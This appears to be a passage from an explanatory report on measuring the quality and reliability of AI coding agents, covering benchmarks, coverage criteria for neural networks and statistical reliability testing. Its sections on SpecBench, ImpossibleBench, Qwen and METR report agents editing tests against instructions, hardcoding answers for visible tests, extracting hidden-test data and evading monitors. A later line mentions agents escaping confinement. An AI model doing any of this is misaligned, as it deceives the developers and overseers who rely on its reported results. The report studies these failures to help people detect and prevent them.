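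Training makes exploits more frequent because it reinforces whatever earned the reward. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which reinforcement learning raised the exploit rate from 0.6% to 13.9%. If attempts were independent, a batch of 16 would have a 9% chance of including at least one exploit at the lower rate and a 91% chance at the higher one.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an early study of how optimising a proxy affects true quality, didn't cover such manipulation because its models weren't capable of it. It warned that its formulas might break down for models that were. Researchers now measure the behaviour directly.

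### Programs that pass only the visible tests

SpecBench, which appeared in May 2026, measures how far visible test results overstate a program's quality. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent builds a whole system from a written specification. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a parser for JSON, a common data format, to about 110,000 lines for an operating-system kernel.

While it works, the agent can run visible tests that check features one at a time. Held-out tests then check the same features in combination. For a database, separate visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a held-out test may need all three in one query. The specification requires these combinations to work. The benchmark's "reward hacking gap" is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

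Zhao and colleagues ran about 2,000 trials with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several other models. Every model could score nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code, the agent that ran Opus 4.6, scored 43 to 48 points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones, depending on the strategy for choosing which version of its program to develop further.

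Larger tasks tended to have larger gaps. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines and 100 points among those with more than 25,000. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size. But size predicted the gap only roughly (R² = 0.21), and some small tasks also had difficult interactions between features.

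The most extreme example is a C compiler written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. At one point, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. It later produced a 2,900-line table of the expected output for each visible test program, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search strategy kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests, so it selected the table over the real compiler.

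More searching did not reliably close the gap, and the largest gaps often widened as the search continued. An earlier study by the same team, which the paper reprints, found a similar trend when agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The visible score was a program's speed in isolation, and the hidden measure was how fast a whole AI model trained with the program installed. The gap between success rates on the two measures grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

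### Gaming or failure to generalise

Most of SpecBench's reward hacking gap seems to come from agents building features that work separately but not together. When the researchers inspected the generated programs, they found few deliberate exploits and far more failures of this kind. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. The paper says this was not deliberate reward hacking.

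Even without gaming, a system can score lower on tests that combine features than on tests of single features. If each feature works in 95% of situations and failures are independent, tests of one feature will pass 95% of the time and tests that need four will pass 81% of the time, a gap of 14 points.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line compiler under human supervision, and the compiler passed a standard collection of more than 900 test programs. Nobody had optimised it on SpecBench, where it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The median gap for autonomous agents on the same task was 55 points. Almost all the compiler's failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. The collection used during development contained only valid programs, so it could not have exposed the problem.

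The cause of a gap matters little to a user whose database query fails, but it matters to the developer because different causes need different fixes. Denying an agent access to the tests may stop it from cheating, but it won't help an agent that doesn't know how to make the features work together.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) isolates gaming by using tasks that an honest agent cannot pass. It takes problems from existing benchmarks and changes the tests to contradict the task description. For example, if a function should return 4 for a given input, the altered test might expect 5. The prompt in the main experiments told agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop to report any test that was wrong. A pass therefore shows that the agent broke the specification.

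One version of the benchmark changed a single expected value in the tests. Another kept the original test and added one that contradicted it, so that the same call had to return both 4 and 5, for example. On 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with a changed value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On short programming-contest problems with a single changed value, it passed 2.9%.

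Some agents edited the tests although they were told not to. Others wrote code that recognised the test input, gave different answers to repeated calls or made any comparison come out equal. Agents committed more violations on easier tasks, perhaps because they need to understand a project before they can find a shortcut.

A violation doesn't prove that the agent meant to deceive anyone. In ordinary projects, a test sometimes reflects a requirement more accurately than an outdated description, so an agent that followed a single changed value might have made a reasonable guess. This explanation doesn't work when two tests contradict each other. Even so, in one case Claude Opus 4.1 justified its code as a way to keep old settings working, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had simply misunderstood the task.

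The 76% also doesn't measure the share of GPT-5's ordinary passes that involve cheating. Every pass in ImpossibleBench requires violating the specification, whereas an agent given correct tests can pass by writing correct code.

Stronger models had smaller gaps on SpecBench, which suggests that the gap mostly measures a lack of skill. On ImpossibleBench, stronger models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A more capable model may therefore need less help building a working program but more supervision to make sure it follows the specification.

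### Shortcuts in training and evaluation

Similar behaviour appears when developers train models on tests. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, reviewed the actions of one of its own models on training tasks like those in SWE-bench. It sorted the suspicious behaviour into two groups:

- **Using weaknesses in the environment:** mining the project's history, changing the tests or grading software, fitting code to visible tests, or writing a patch with the evaluator in mind.
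- **Looking for the answer elsewhere:** retrieving an existing solution or looking up the published fix.

The most common of these shortcuts was fitting code to visible tests, which occurred in 30% of runs. The team had already closed some known loopholes, and runs that used weaknesses in the environment passed less often than average. Agents may turn to shortcuts when they are already struggling, so the lower pass rate doesn't show that the behaviour was harmless. Only about 4% of runs retrieved an existing solution, but these passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall.

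A fix that an agent copied from a published source may be good code, and passing the tests can be valid evidence of that. But the pass can be misleading evidence about the agent, because there will be no published fix to copy when a company uses the agent on a new fault.

Cheating can also make an evaluation almost impossible to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

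| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Excluding the attempts didn't solve the problem, because it left several of the long tasks with no data. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate is not a fixed property of the model.

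### Fewer warnings without better code

A system can also be optimised on a static analyser's warnings. In a feedback loop, a model writes code, the analyser lists warnings and the model revises the code to remove them. Comparing the result with a single attempt is unfair because the loop uses several calls to the model. Kadam therefore compared nine techniques, including this loop, with best-of-*n* sampling under the same limit on calls, where best-of-*n* chose among its attempts mainly by their analyser warnings.

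In the security results for Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model allowed four calls per task, the analyser loop beat best-of-*n* on warning counts but not on other measures of quality. Two benchmarks, CWEval and BaxBench, run tests or attacks on the finished program instead of counting warnings.

| Method | Security warnings per 1,000 lines | Working and secure on CWEval | Working and secure on BaxBench |
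|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 4.53 | 49.5% | 33.0% |
| Best of four | 3.56 | 55.4% | 40.1% |
| Analyser loop | 1.78 | 56.3% | 38.4% |

The loop produced half as many warnings as best-of-four, but the differences on the other two measures were within the margin of error. Someone who looked only at the warnings would conclude that the loop had made the code much safer.

Results for maintainability were similar. Across four models, the loop produced 61% to 64% fewer maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines than a single attempt. But an AI judge rated the loop's code lower than best-of-four code on every model, and human ratings showed no clear difference. Models fine-tuned to produce fewer warnings also beat best-of-*n* only on warning counts.

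Kadam then compared 66 published techniques with best-of-*n* on Gemma 4 31B, judging each technique on its primary target. One was better than best-of-*n* by more than the margin of error, 22 were worse and 43 were too close to separate. With 66 comparisons, chance alone would produce about two apparent wins. The security techniques showed the same pattern as the analyser loop. 23 of the 29 had fewer detected problems than best-of-*n*, but only six produced a larger share of code that both worked and was secure.

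These results come from one mid-sized model and mostly short Python tasks, so they don't rule out larger benefits elsewhere. But they show that a fall in warnings is poor evidence of better code if those warnings guided the work.

As the number of attempts rose, best-of-*n* kept reducing maintainability warnings, but with both Gemma models the selected code passed fewer hidden tests on HumanEval+, EvalPlus's stricter version of HumanEval. Under the normal formula, more attempts can't reduce quality as long as the correlation is positive. Either fewer warnings did not indicate correctness among these attempts, or they stopped indicating it at the extreme scores that best-of-*n* selected.

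### Evidence on the remedies

In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests from agents reduced violations almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks because they could no longer use test results to correct mistakes. Making the tests read-only prevented agents from editing them and restored most of the lost performance, but agents could still write code that recognised particular inputs.

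Developers can get both benefits by giving an agent one set of tests and holding out another for the final check, as SpecBench does. Its held-out tests exposed the compiler that was really a table of answers. This only works if the agent can't access the held-out tests, and METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol extracting information about hidden tests. Held-out tests also become an optimisation target if a team repeatedly compares versions on them and releases the winner.

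Adding visible tests is less dependable. When Zhao and colleagues showed agents some tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9. It rose by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. The researchers suggest that extra tests help an agent that has the skill but lacks the information, and may make matters worse when the combinations are too hard for it.

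Several independent measures can be much better than one. If *k* measures each have correlation *r* with true quality and their errors are independent, their average has correlation

*r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*²).

If four measures each had a correlation of 0.3 with true quality and their errors were independent, their combined score would have a correlation of 0.53. The best-scoring of 16 attempts would then average 0.94 standard deviations above the mean in true quality, compared with 0.53 using a single measure. But four analysers that all penalise long files share much of the same error, so combining them helps far less. SonarQube can also import Pylint's warnings, in which case the two agree partly because they report the same warnings. Even independent measures don't protect against an agent that can tamper with all of them.

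Of the 628 studies in Kadam's review, only 70 measured any aspect of quality other than the one they were trying to improve. Kadam recommends requiring code to pass tests before giving it credit for quality, and then evaluating it with a different measurement tool from the one that guided the work.

Clearer instructions are easy to add and sometimes very effective. On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one that told it to stop if a test was wrong. Under the strict prompt, o3 still passed 33% of the time. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Adding a formal way to stop and ask for human help then reduced it to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. This option also works only if someone is available to respond.

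A model can also review the agent's work. In ImpossibleBench, these monitors caught 86% to 89% of violations on short problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger tasks. Self-review was even less consistent. SpecBench periodically asked agents whether they were exploiting the score. One setting reduced the rate of hollow improvements on graphics-processor code from 78.5% to 61.5%, but two others had no benefit. On a second set of tasks, the rate rose from 44.1% to 64.8% when agents were asked after every improvement.

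The effect of optimisation also depends on what the grader examines. The Qwen Team used AI graders to reward models for building web pages. When the grader saw only source code and screenshots, the models learned to write longer and longer code. When the grader opened each page in a browser and tried its functions, code length stayed stable and the results were better. Extra code that does nothing is less likely to raise the score when the grader tests how the page works.

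The team also monitored agents' actions during training and penalised suspicious shortcuts. The table shows the average results on three versions of SWE-bench, where a clean pass is one that didn't trigger the monitor.

| Training | Clean passes | Passes with a detected shortcut | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without monitoring | 40.2% | 28.6% | 68.8% |
| With monitoring | 60.5% | 0.6% | 61.1% |

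The raw pass rate fell by nearly 8 points while clean passes rose by 20, so a company choosing by raw pass rate would have picked the wrong version. But the same monitor was used to apply the penalty and measure the outcome, so some of the improvement may reflect shortcuts it no longer detected. The Qwen Team updated the monitor during training to look for new shortcuts, which reduces this risk but does not remove it. METR raises a related concern that if future models show far less misbehaviour, they may have learned to avoid detection.

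Human reviewers can notice failures that no automatic measure covers. In a study that Kadam cites, reviewers rejected 55% of code revisions that had passed CodeQL's checks. Maintainers also rejected many patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. But review is slow, and people can overlook a whole class of requirements when their test suite omits it, as happened with the supervised C compiler.

Users' reactions are easier to collect than formal reviews but harder to interpret. The Qwen Team used a model to label developers' replies in about 125,000 conversations with a coding assistant. After the opening requests, 20% of the replies were negative, 3.5% positive and the rest neutral. A developer who moves on without comment may have checked the code or may not have found the fault yet. A team that can't review every change can estimate how many passes are false by having people examine a random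 sample of the changes that passed.

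## Coverage measures for neural networks and for the code around them

Ordinary test coverage provides hardly any evidence about a model's answers, so researchers have devised coverage measures for the model itself. Ordinary coverage is still useful for the software around the model.

### Why one input can cover a whole model

The Python program below runs a tiny neural network that should return the distance between two numbers. Each neuron (`h1`, `h2` and the output) multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. `h1` and `h2` then replace a negative sum with zero.

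```python
def relu(z):
    return max(0, z)

def distance(a, b, w):
    h1 = relu(w[0]*a + w[1]*b + w[2])
    h2 = relu(w[3]*a + w[4]*b + w[5])
    return w[6]*h1 + w[7]*h2
```

With the weights [1, −1, 0, −1, 1, 0, 1, 1], the network is right for every pair of numbers. But if the smaller number was 3 in every training example, training could instead produce [1, −1, 0, 0, 1, −3, 1, 1], which makes `h2` subtract 3, rather than *a*, from *b*. This network is right on all its training examples, but for *a* = 1 and *b* = 5 it returns 2 instead of 4.

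Both networks use the same program, which has no decisions, so one test of either network gives 100% statement and branch coverage. The faulty network differs from the good one only in its weights, which coverage doesn't measure.

A large language model works in a similar way with billions of weights. The program calculates the next piece of text, adds it to what came before, and repeats until the model produces an end marker. A longer answer just runs the same lines of code more times. Some lines run only in special cases, such as when a prompt is too long, but a few tests can cover those.

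In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) measured code coverage for 15 networks that classified images, steered cars or detected malware. Ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run every line of each network's Python code, and for most of the networks one input was enough.

### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as an alternative. It is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. For a set of test inputs *T*, a set of neurons *N* and a threshold *t*, it is

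|{*n* ∈ *N* : out(*n*, *x*) > *t* for at least one *x* in *T*}| / |*N*|.

The table applies this to the faulty distance network, with a threshold of 0.

| Input | `h1` | `h2` | Output | Right answer | Neuron coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 67% |
| 3 and 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 1 and 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 100% |

After one test, the inactive `h2` shows that part of the network is untested, much as an uncovered line does in ordinary code. A second test brings neuron coverage to 100%, and both tests pass. But the network gives a wrong answer for the input (1, 5), which produces exactly the same neuron outputs as (3, 5), so no measure based on those outputs could distinguish the two inputs.

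Neuron coverage also depends on the threshold, which the tester chooses. Raising it from 0 to 2 would reduce the coverage of these tests from 100% to 0%. A high threshold weakens the comparison with code coverage, because a neuron just below the threshold can still affect the result, unlike a line of code that never runs.

The ten random inputs in the DeepXplore experiment covered between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons when the threshold was 0.75 and each layer's outputs were scaled to between 0 and 1 where necessary. Neuron coverage is therefore much harder to maximise than line coverage, but it isn't necessarily a good predictor of errors. The full test set for the malicious-PDF detectors reached 100% neuron coverage, although those networks were only about 96% accurate.

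DeepXplore searches for errors by altering inputs to make similar networks give different outputs and to activate neurons that earlier tests missed. Differing outputs serve as the test oracle, since at least one network must be wrong if two classify the same image differently. The tool found thousands of these differences. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left on the original image but turned right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

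The coverage goal contributed less clearly to this success. In three runs on handwritten digits, including it raised neuron coverage by just over a percentage point but yielded 10% to 14% fewer disagreements. Pei and colleagues considered this tradeoff worthwhile because the inputs were more diverse. However, they measured diversity by how much the pixels had changed, and larger changes to an image don't necessarily expose different faults.

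### Tests of the link with errors

Other researchers soon devised finer criteria. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) describes DeepGauge, whose criteria examine neurons' outputs in more detail. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) describes DeepCover, which adapts the idea behind MC/DC to the connections between neurons in neighbouring layers.

Researchers often evaluated such criteria with adversarial inputs, which are altered slightly to make a network err. They found that coverage rose when they added these to a set of ordinary inputs. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) showed that the size of the set was a confounder, as it is in test suites for ordinary software. Adding 5,000 adversarial images to 5,000 ordinary ones raised coverage on one criterion from 58.5% to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary images raised it to 64.5%.

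They therefore compared test sets of equal size on nine combinations of network and data, covering images, driving and speech. Pairing these with several ways of generating adversarial inputs gave 29 cases. For each case, they made 500 test sets of 1,000 inputs, varied the share of adversarial inputs at random, and correlated that share with coverage. The table shows how often the correlation was at least 0.4, which they call moderate.

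| Criterion | What the tests have to reach | Cases with a correlation of at least 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | An output above the threshold | 0 of 29 |
| Top-*k* neuron coverage | A place among the *k* highest outputs in the neuron's layer | 2 of 29 |
| *k*-multisection coverage | Each of *k* sections of the neuron's range in training | 1 of 29 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | Outputs below and above that range | 3 of 29 |
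| Strong neuron activation coverage | Outputs above that range | 5 of 29 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | Each section of a scale of how improbable the network's response is, given the training data | 13 of 29 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | Each section of a scale of how far the response is from those in training | 5 of 25 |

For *k*-multisection coverage, the correlation was negative in 13 cases, where test sets with more adversarial inputs tended to have lower coverage. Surprise coverage did better, perhaps because it compares the network's response with its responses in training instead of counting the parts that the tests activate. But its results were sensitive to the cut-off for excluding very unusual inputs. When Chen and colleagues lowered the cut-off, most of the correlations they rechecked became negative, including one that fell from 0.71 to −0.86.

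They also measured the correlation between coverage and the network's error rate on test sets made up only of ordinary inputs. No criterion reached a correlation of 0.4 on any combination. These test sets are closer to normal use, but error rates differ little between random sets of ordinary inputs, so the study could have missed a real relation. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) cites other work that questioned whether raising neuron coverage is a meaningful goal when generating tests.

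### Criteria for language models

The networks in those studies were small by current standards, and most processed images. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven criteria on language models. They needed access to the models' internal values, so they used openly available models, including BERT, GPT-2 and a Llama model with 7 billion weights. These are much older and smaller than today's leading models.

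They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions of each, one that the model still classified correctly and one that it got wrong. In a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, for example, changing "How" to "Htow" had no effect, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reversed the answer. If coverage were sensitive to errors, adding the misclassified texts should have raised it much more than adding the others.

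The coverage gains from harmless and harmful alterations differed by only about 0.3 percentage points on average. In the models built like GPT-2 and Llama, for example, neuron boundary coverage rose by 21.6 points with the harmless alterations and by 22.1 with the harmful ones. Several of the differences were statistically significant, but nearly all the extra coverage came from adding new texts, whether or not the model got them wrong.

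In the same study, however, coverage usually ranked test sets correctly by how varied their texts were (26 of 33 classification settings) and by how well they represented different categories (30 of 33). A tester could use coverage to notice that a large test set consists mostly of near-copies.

Coverage also helped in searching for errors. Random changes to texts, such as replacing words with synonyms, produced 1,589 adversarial inputs in 10,000 attempts. Keeping and building on changes that raised any of three coverage criteria increased the number to 2,045. Using neuron coverage alone produced 1,604, and the small gain over random changes could easily be due to chance. The combined criteria are therefore a reasonable guide to where to search next, even though a high final score is poor evidence that few errors remain.

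Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RACC* that criteria based on individual neurons are unsuitable for testing the safety of language models. Some of these criteria require recording every neuron's range over the training data, which is impractical for a very large model. Most neurons also have little to do with safety, so a harmless change of subject can raise coverage as much as a new kind of attack.

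RACC instead measures coverage of concepts related to safety. It runs a small set of harmful prompts through the model, records the internal values at one layer, and finds the main directions in which those values vary. For a new prompt *x*, it then calculates the strength of concept *j* as

*fⱼ*(*x*) = *vⱼ*ᵀ(*h*(*x*) − *μ*₀),

where *h*(*x*) is the list of internal values for the prompt, *μ*₀ is their average over the harmful prompts and *vⱼ* is a direction. With just two internal values, suppose the average is (1, 1), the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and a new prompt gives (3, 2). The strength is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1, or 2. Six criteria then measure how well a set of test prompts covers the concepts, separately and in combination.

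Wei and colleagues report that, on several models, varied jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around a model's safety training, raised coverage under these criteria, while repetitive or harmless prompts added little. Neuron-level criteria did not show this difference. If other teams confirm the result, RACC could help testers choose which attacks to try. But the score describes the prompts, so a model could have high coverage whether it refused all of them or obeyed all of them. The concepts also depend on the initial set of prompts, so a type of harm missing from that set may be poorly represented.

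### The software around a model

Ordinary test coverage is much more useful for the code that connects a model to other systems. In an agent, this code turns the model's text into commands, checks whether the agent is allowed to run them, retries tools that fail and records each action. Pan and colleagues list failures such as skipped checks, endless retries and changes in data format that break an interface. Developers can test for many of these without running the model, by supplying fixed text in place of its output.

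Suppose a shop's support agent uses this function to look up a customer's orders.

```python
def find_orders(search, customer):
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return search(customer)
        except TimeoutError:
            log("search timed out")
    return []
```

If the search times out three times, the function returns an empty list, which is also the correct result for a customer with no orders. The model may then tell someone waiting for a parcel that they never ordered anything. A more capable model wouldn't solve the problem, because the result contains no sign that the search failed.

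A test in which the search works runs only the first three lines of the function's body. The coverage report marks the other three lines as unrun, which should lead the developer to add a test in which every search times out.

```python
def always_times_out(customer):
    raise TimeoutError

with pytest.raises(TimeoutError):
    find_orders(always_times_out, "C-1042")
```

The last two lines require `find_orders` to report the timeout as an error. The function returns an empty list instead, so the test fails and exposes the fault. A test that expected an empty list would give the same coverage but treat the faulty behavior as correct, as the model's test of `equals` did.

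Permission checks justify stricter coverage, such as MC/DC. If the agent may issue a refund only when the amount is below $50 and the customer has confirmed it, MC/DC requires a test of an unconfirmed refund below $50, but branch coverage doesn't.

Such tests can support a firmer conclusion than tests of the model's answers, because the check depends on two values, not on the wording of a conversation. A working check blocks an unconfirmed refund regardless of why the model requested it. Pan and colleagues recommend using permission checks that the agent cannot waive and restricting the agent's authority as if it were an untrusted account.

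However, a permission check covers only the actions that pass through it. Pan and colleagues cite cybersecurity evaluations in which agents escaped their confinement or used an available network connection to affect real systems. The check also lets through mistakes that meet its conditions. If the model misreads an order and requests a confirmed $40 refund for the wrong item, the surrounding code will issue the refund.

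## How reliability is measured directly

To find out how often a shop's support agent refunds the wrong item, testers have to give it requests like those customers make and count the mistakes. This method, called operational testing, observes failures directly, so it doesn't depend on the assumption that higher test coverage or tidier code comes with fewer failures. But the result applies only to the mix of requests tested, and its precision depends on the number of requests.

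### Sampling from real use

*Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) sets out a systematic way to work out an operational profile and use it to guide testing. Slides by Musa (1999) give part of the profile of a telephone system, in which answered voice calls without a pager make up 18% of operations, unanswered ones 17% and fax calls 15%. A tester who drew 1,000 tests at random from this profile would get about 180, 170 and 150 of these, respectively.

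The table shows how the profile affects the result for an imaginary support agent.

| Request | Share of requests | Failure rate | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 60% | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| Return | 30% | 1% | 0.30% |
| Disputed refund | 10% | 8% | 0.80% |
| All requests | 100% | | 1.16% |

A test set with equal numbers of each type of request would give a failure rate of 3.0%, more than twice the rate customers experience. If disputed refunds later rose to 30% of requests and order-status questions fell to 40%, the true rate would rise to 2.7% without any change to the agent.

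A team can test rare requests more often than they occur in real use if failures on them would be serious. It then estimates the failure rate for each type of request separately and weights the rates by each type's share of real use. If those shares change, it can recalculate the overall rate. Logs of real requests are the best source for the shares, but a team has no logs before launch and has to estimate the shares from similar products.

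### What a clean set of runs supports

Suppose an agent completes *n* test tasks without failing. If its true failure probability is *q* and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *q* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. This gives a limit of 1% after 300 runs without a failure and 0.1% after 3,000. An agent that failed 1% of the time would complete 300 runs without a failure only 4.9% of the time.

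Doctors use the same rule. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues credit it to Hanley, recommend it for samples of more than 30, and remind surgeons to apply it when a report lists no complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication can't rule out a risk of 3%.

A single failure raises the number of runs a team needs. The limits below assume the team chose the number of runs in advance.

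| Failures in *n* runs | 95% upper limit | Runs needed to support one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | About 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | About 6,300 |

The limit also assumes that the test oracle detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, 300 runs with no detected failures support a limit of 2%, not 1%. This matters for coding agents because some wrong patches pass benchmark tests.

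Another way to interpret a clean record is to ask how long it will probably last. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, answered this with Bayes' rule for an observer who knows nothing about the program beforehand. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of at least *t* more is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. An observer with good reason to trust the program would give better odds, but much of that confidence would come from the earlier belief. For example, someone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in those odds before testing starts.

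### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

Some systems need to be far more reliable than this. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a requirement in civil aviation of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures. They treated failures as random because the inputs arrive unpredictably, even though the software follows fixed rules.

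| Copies under test at once | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the target would take three times as long, without a single failure. Butler and Finelli thought that a budget would rarely cover more than ten copies of the expensive fault-tolerant systems they had in mind.

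Testing and repairing a program until it meets a very high reliability target can take impractically long. A reliability growth model uses the times between past failures to predict how reliable the repaired program will be. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 as its developers removed bugs. They extrapolated the trend and found that the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs, but that the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years to show up.

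Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to find the faults that cause the most failures first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

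A repair can also introduce a new fault. Until the repaired program has run for a long time, nobody can be sure it is even as reliable as the old one. A team that fixes its agent after a failure on run 2,900 can't claim 3,000 clean runs after another 100 tasks.

Butler and Finelli describe one exception, a system that rarely receives inputs. If each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected testing time falls to about 32 years for a system that receives one input an hour, and to 16 days for one that receives one a month. AI agents also receive relatively few tasks, but each test may take as long as the task itself, which would remove most of that saving in time.

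Computers have since become much faster and cheaper, so testers can simulate far more operation. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) says the limit is then how far testers can trust the software that runs the tests and the test oracle, which decides whether each run was correct. If the oracle can't recognise a certain kind of failure, more clean runs provide no further evidence about that kind.

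They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit on the reliability that testing can demonstrate, often a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per use. The limit depends on the system, the budget and the confidence required. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes a similar position in IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronic systems. The standard highly recommends statistical testing for validating the most critical software, but also states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

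Few AI agents have to meet aviation targets, but even much weaker targets take a lot of work to verify. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks a day and its owner will tolerate one failure a year. That is one failure in 36,500 tasks, and supporting that rate takes about 110,000 runs without a failure. The runs may be practical, since a team can run many copies of the agent at once. But if a person needs 15 minutes to check each result, checking them all would take nearly 14 years of full-time work. An automatic grader reduces that work, but its mistakes limit how reliable the team can claim the agent is.

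### Dependent runs and changing conditions

Agent tests often violate the assumption that results are independent. Suppose a team runs ten tasks 30 times each without a failure. If the agent always behaves the same way on a given task, the 300 runs contain only ten separate results, and the upper limit on the failure rate for new tasks is 26%, not 1%. Repeated runs help measure consistency, but they are a poor substitute for testing a wider range of tasks.

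Failures may also cluster in time, for example when a tool breaks for a day. Pan and colleagues show this in California's records of how often self-driving cars left autonomous mode on public roads. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. An analysis that assumed independence showed the rate per mile falling by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 points. Allowing for the extra variation raised the standard error to 1.6 points, and the trend was no longer distinguishable from zero.

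Assuming that failures are independent is especially risky when one agent checks another. If each agent independently fails on 5% of tasks, both fail on 0.25%. But if a tenth of tasks are hard, and each agent independently fails on half of those and none of the rest, each still fails on 5% of tasks while both fail on 2.5%, ten times as many. Littlewood and Strigini gave this explanation for why programs written by separate teams fail together more often than independence would imply. Agents that share a model have even more in common, and Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which such agents strongly tended to fail on the same tasks.

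An agent with memory can carry a mistake from one task to the next. If it wrongly records that a customer has received a refund, it may mishandle every later request from that customer. Tests that start each task with an empty memory can't detect such errors.

The operational profile is also less stable for agents. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University point out that an agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that its designers did not list in advance. They conclude that there is no fixed distribution of tasks over which to calculate a failure rate. Users may also change what they ask for, perhaps giving harder tasks to an agent that did well on easy ones.

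Test results may no longer hold once the agent changes, so Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change and retesting whatever it affects. Frequent changes can therefore limit how low a failure rate a team can demonstrate. If a team rewrites the prompt every week, has time for 300 runs a week and treats each version as new, it can never show that the version in use fails less than 1% of the time.

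These problems are easier to manage when the reliability claim is narrow. A team could keep the model version the same, restrict an agent to refunds below $50, take test cases from the past month's requests and repeat the test every month. The team would then have a measured failure rate for those refunds, though it would be weak evidence about the agent's other work.

### What an average success rate hides

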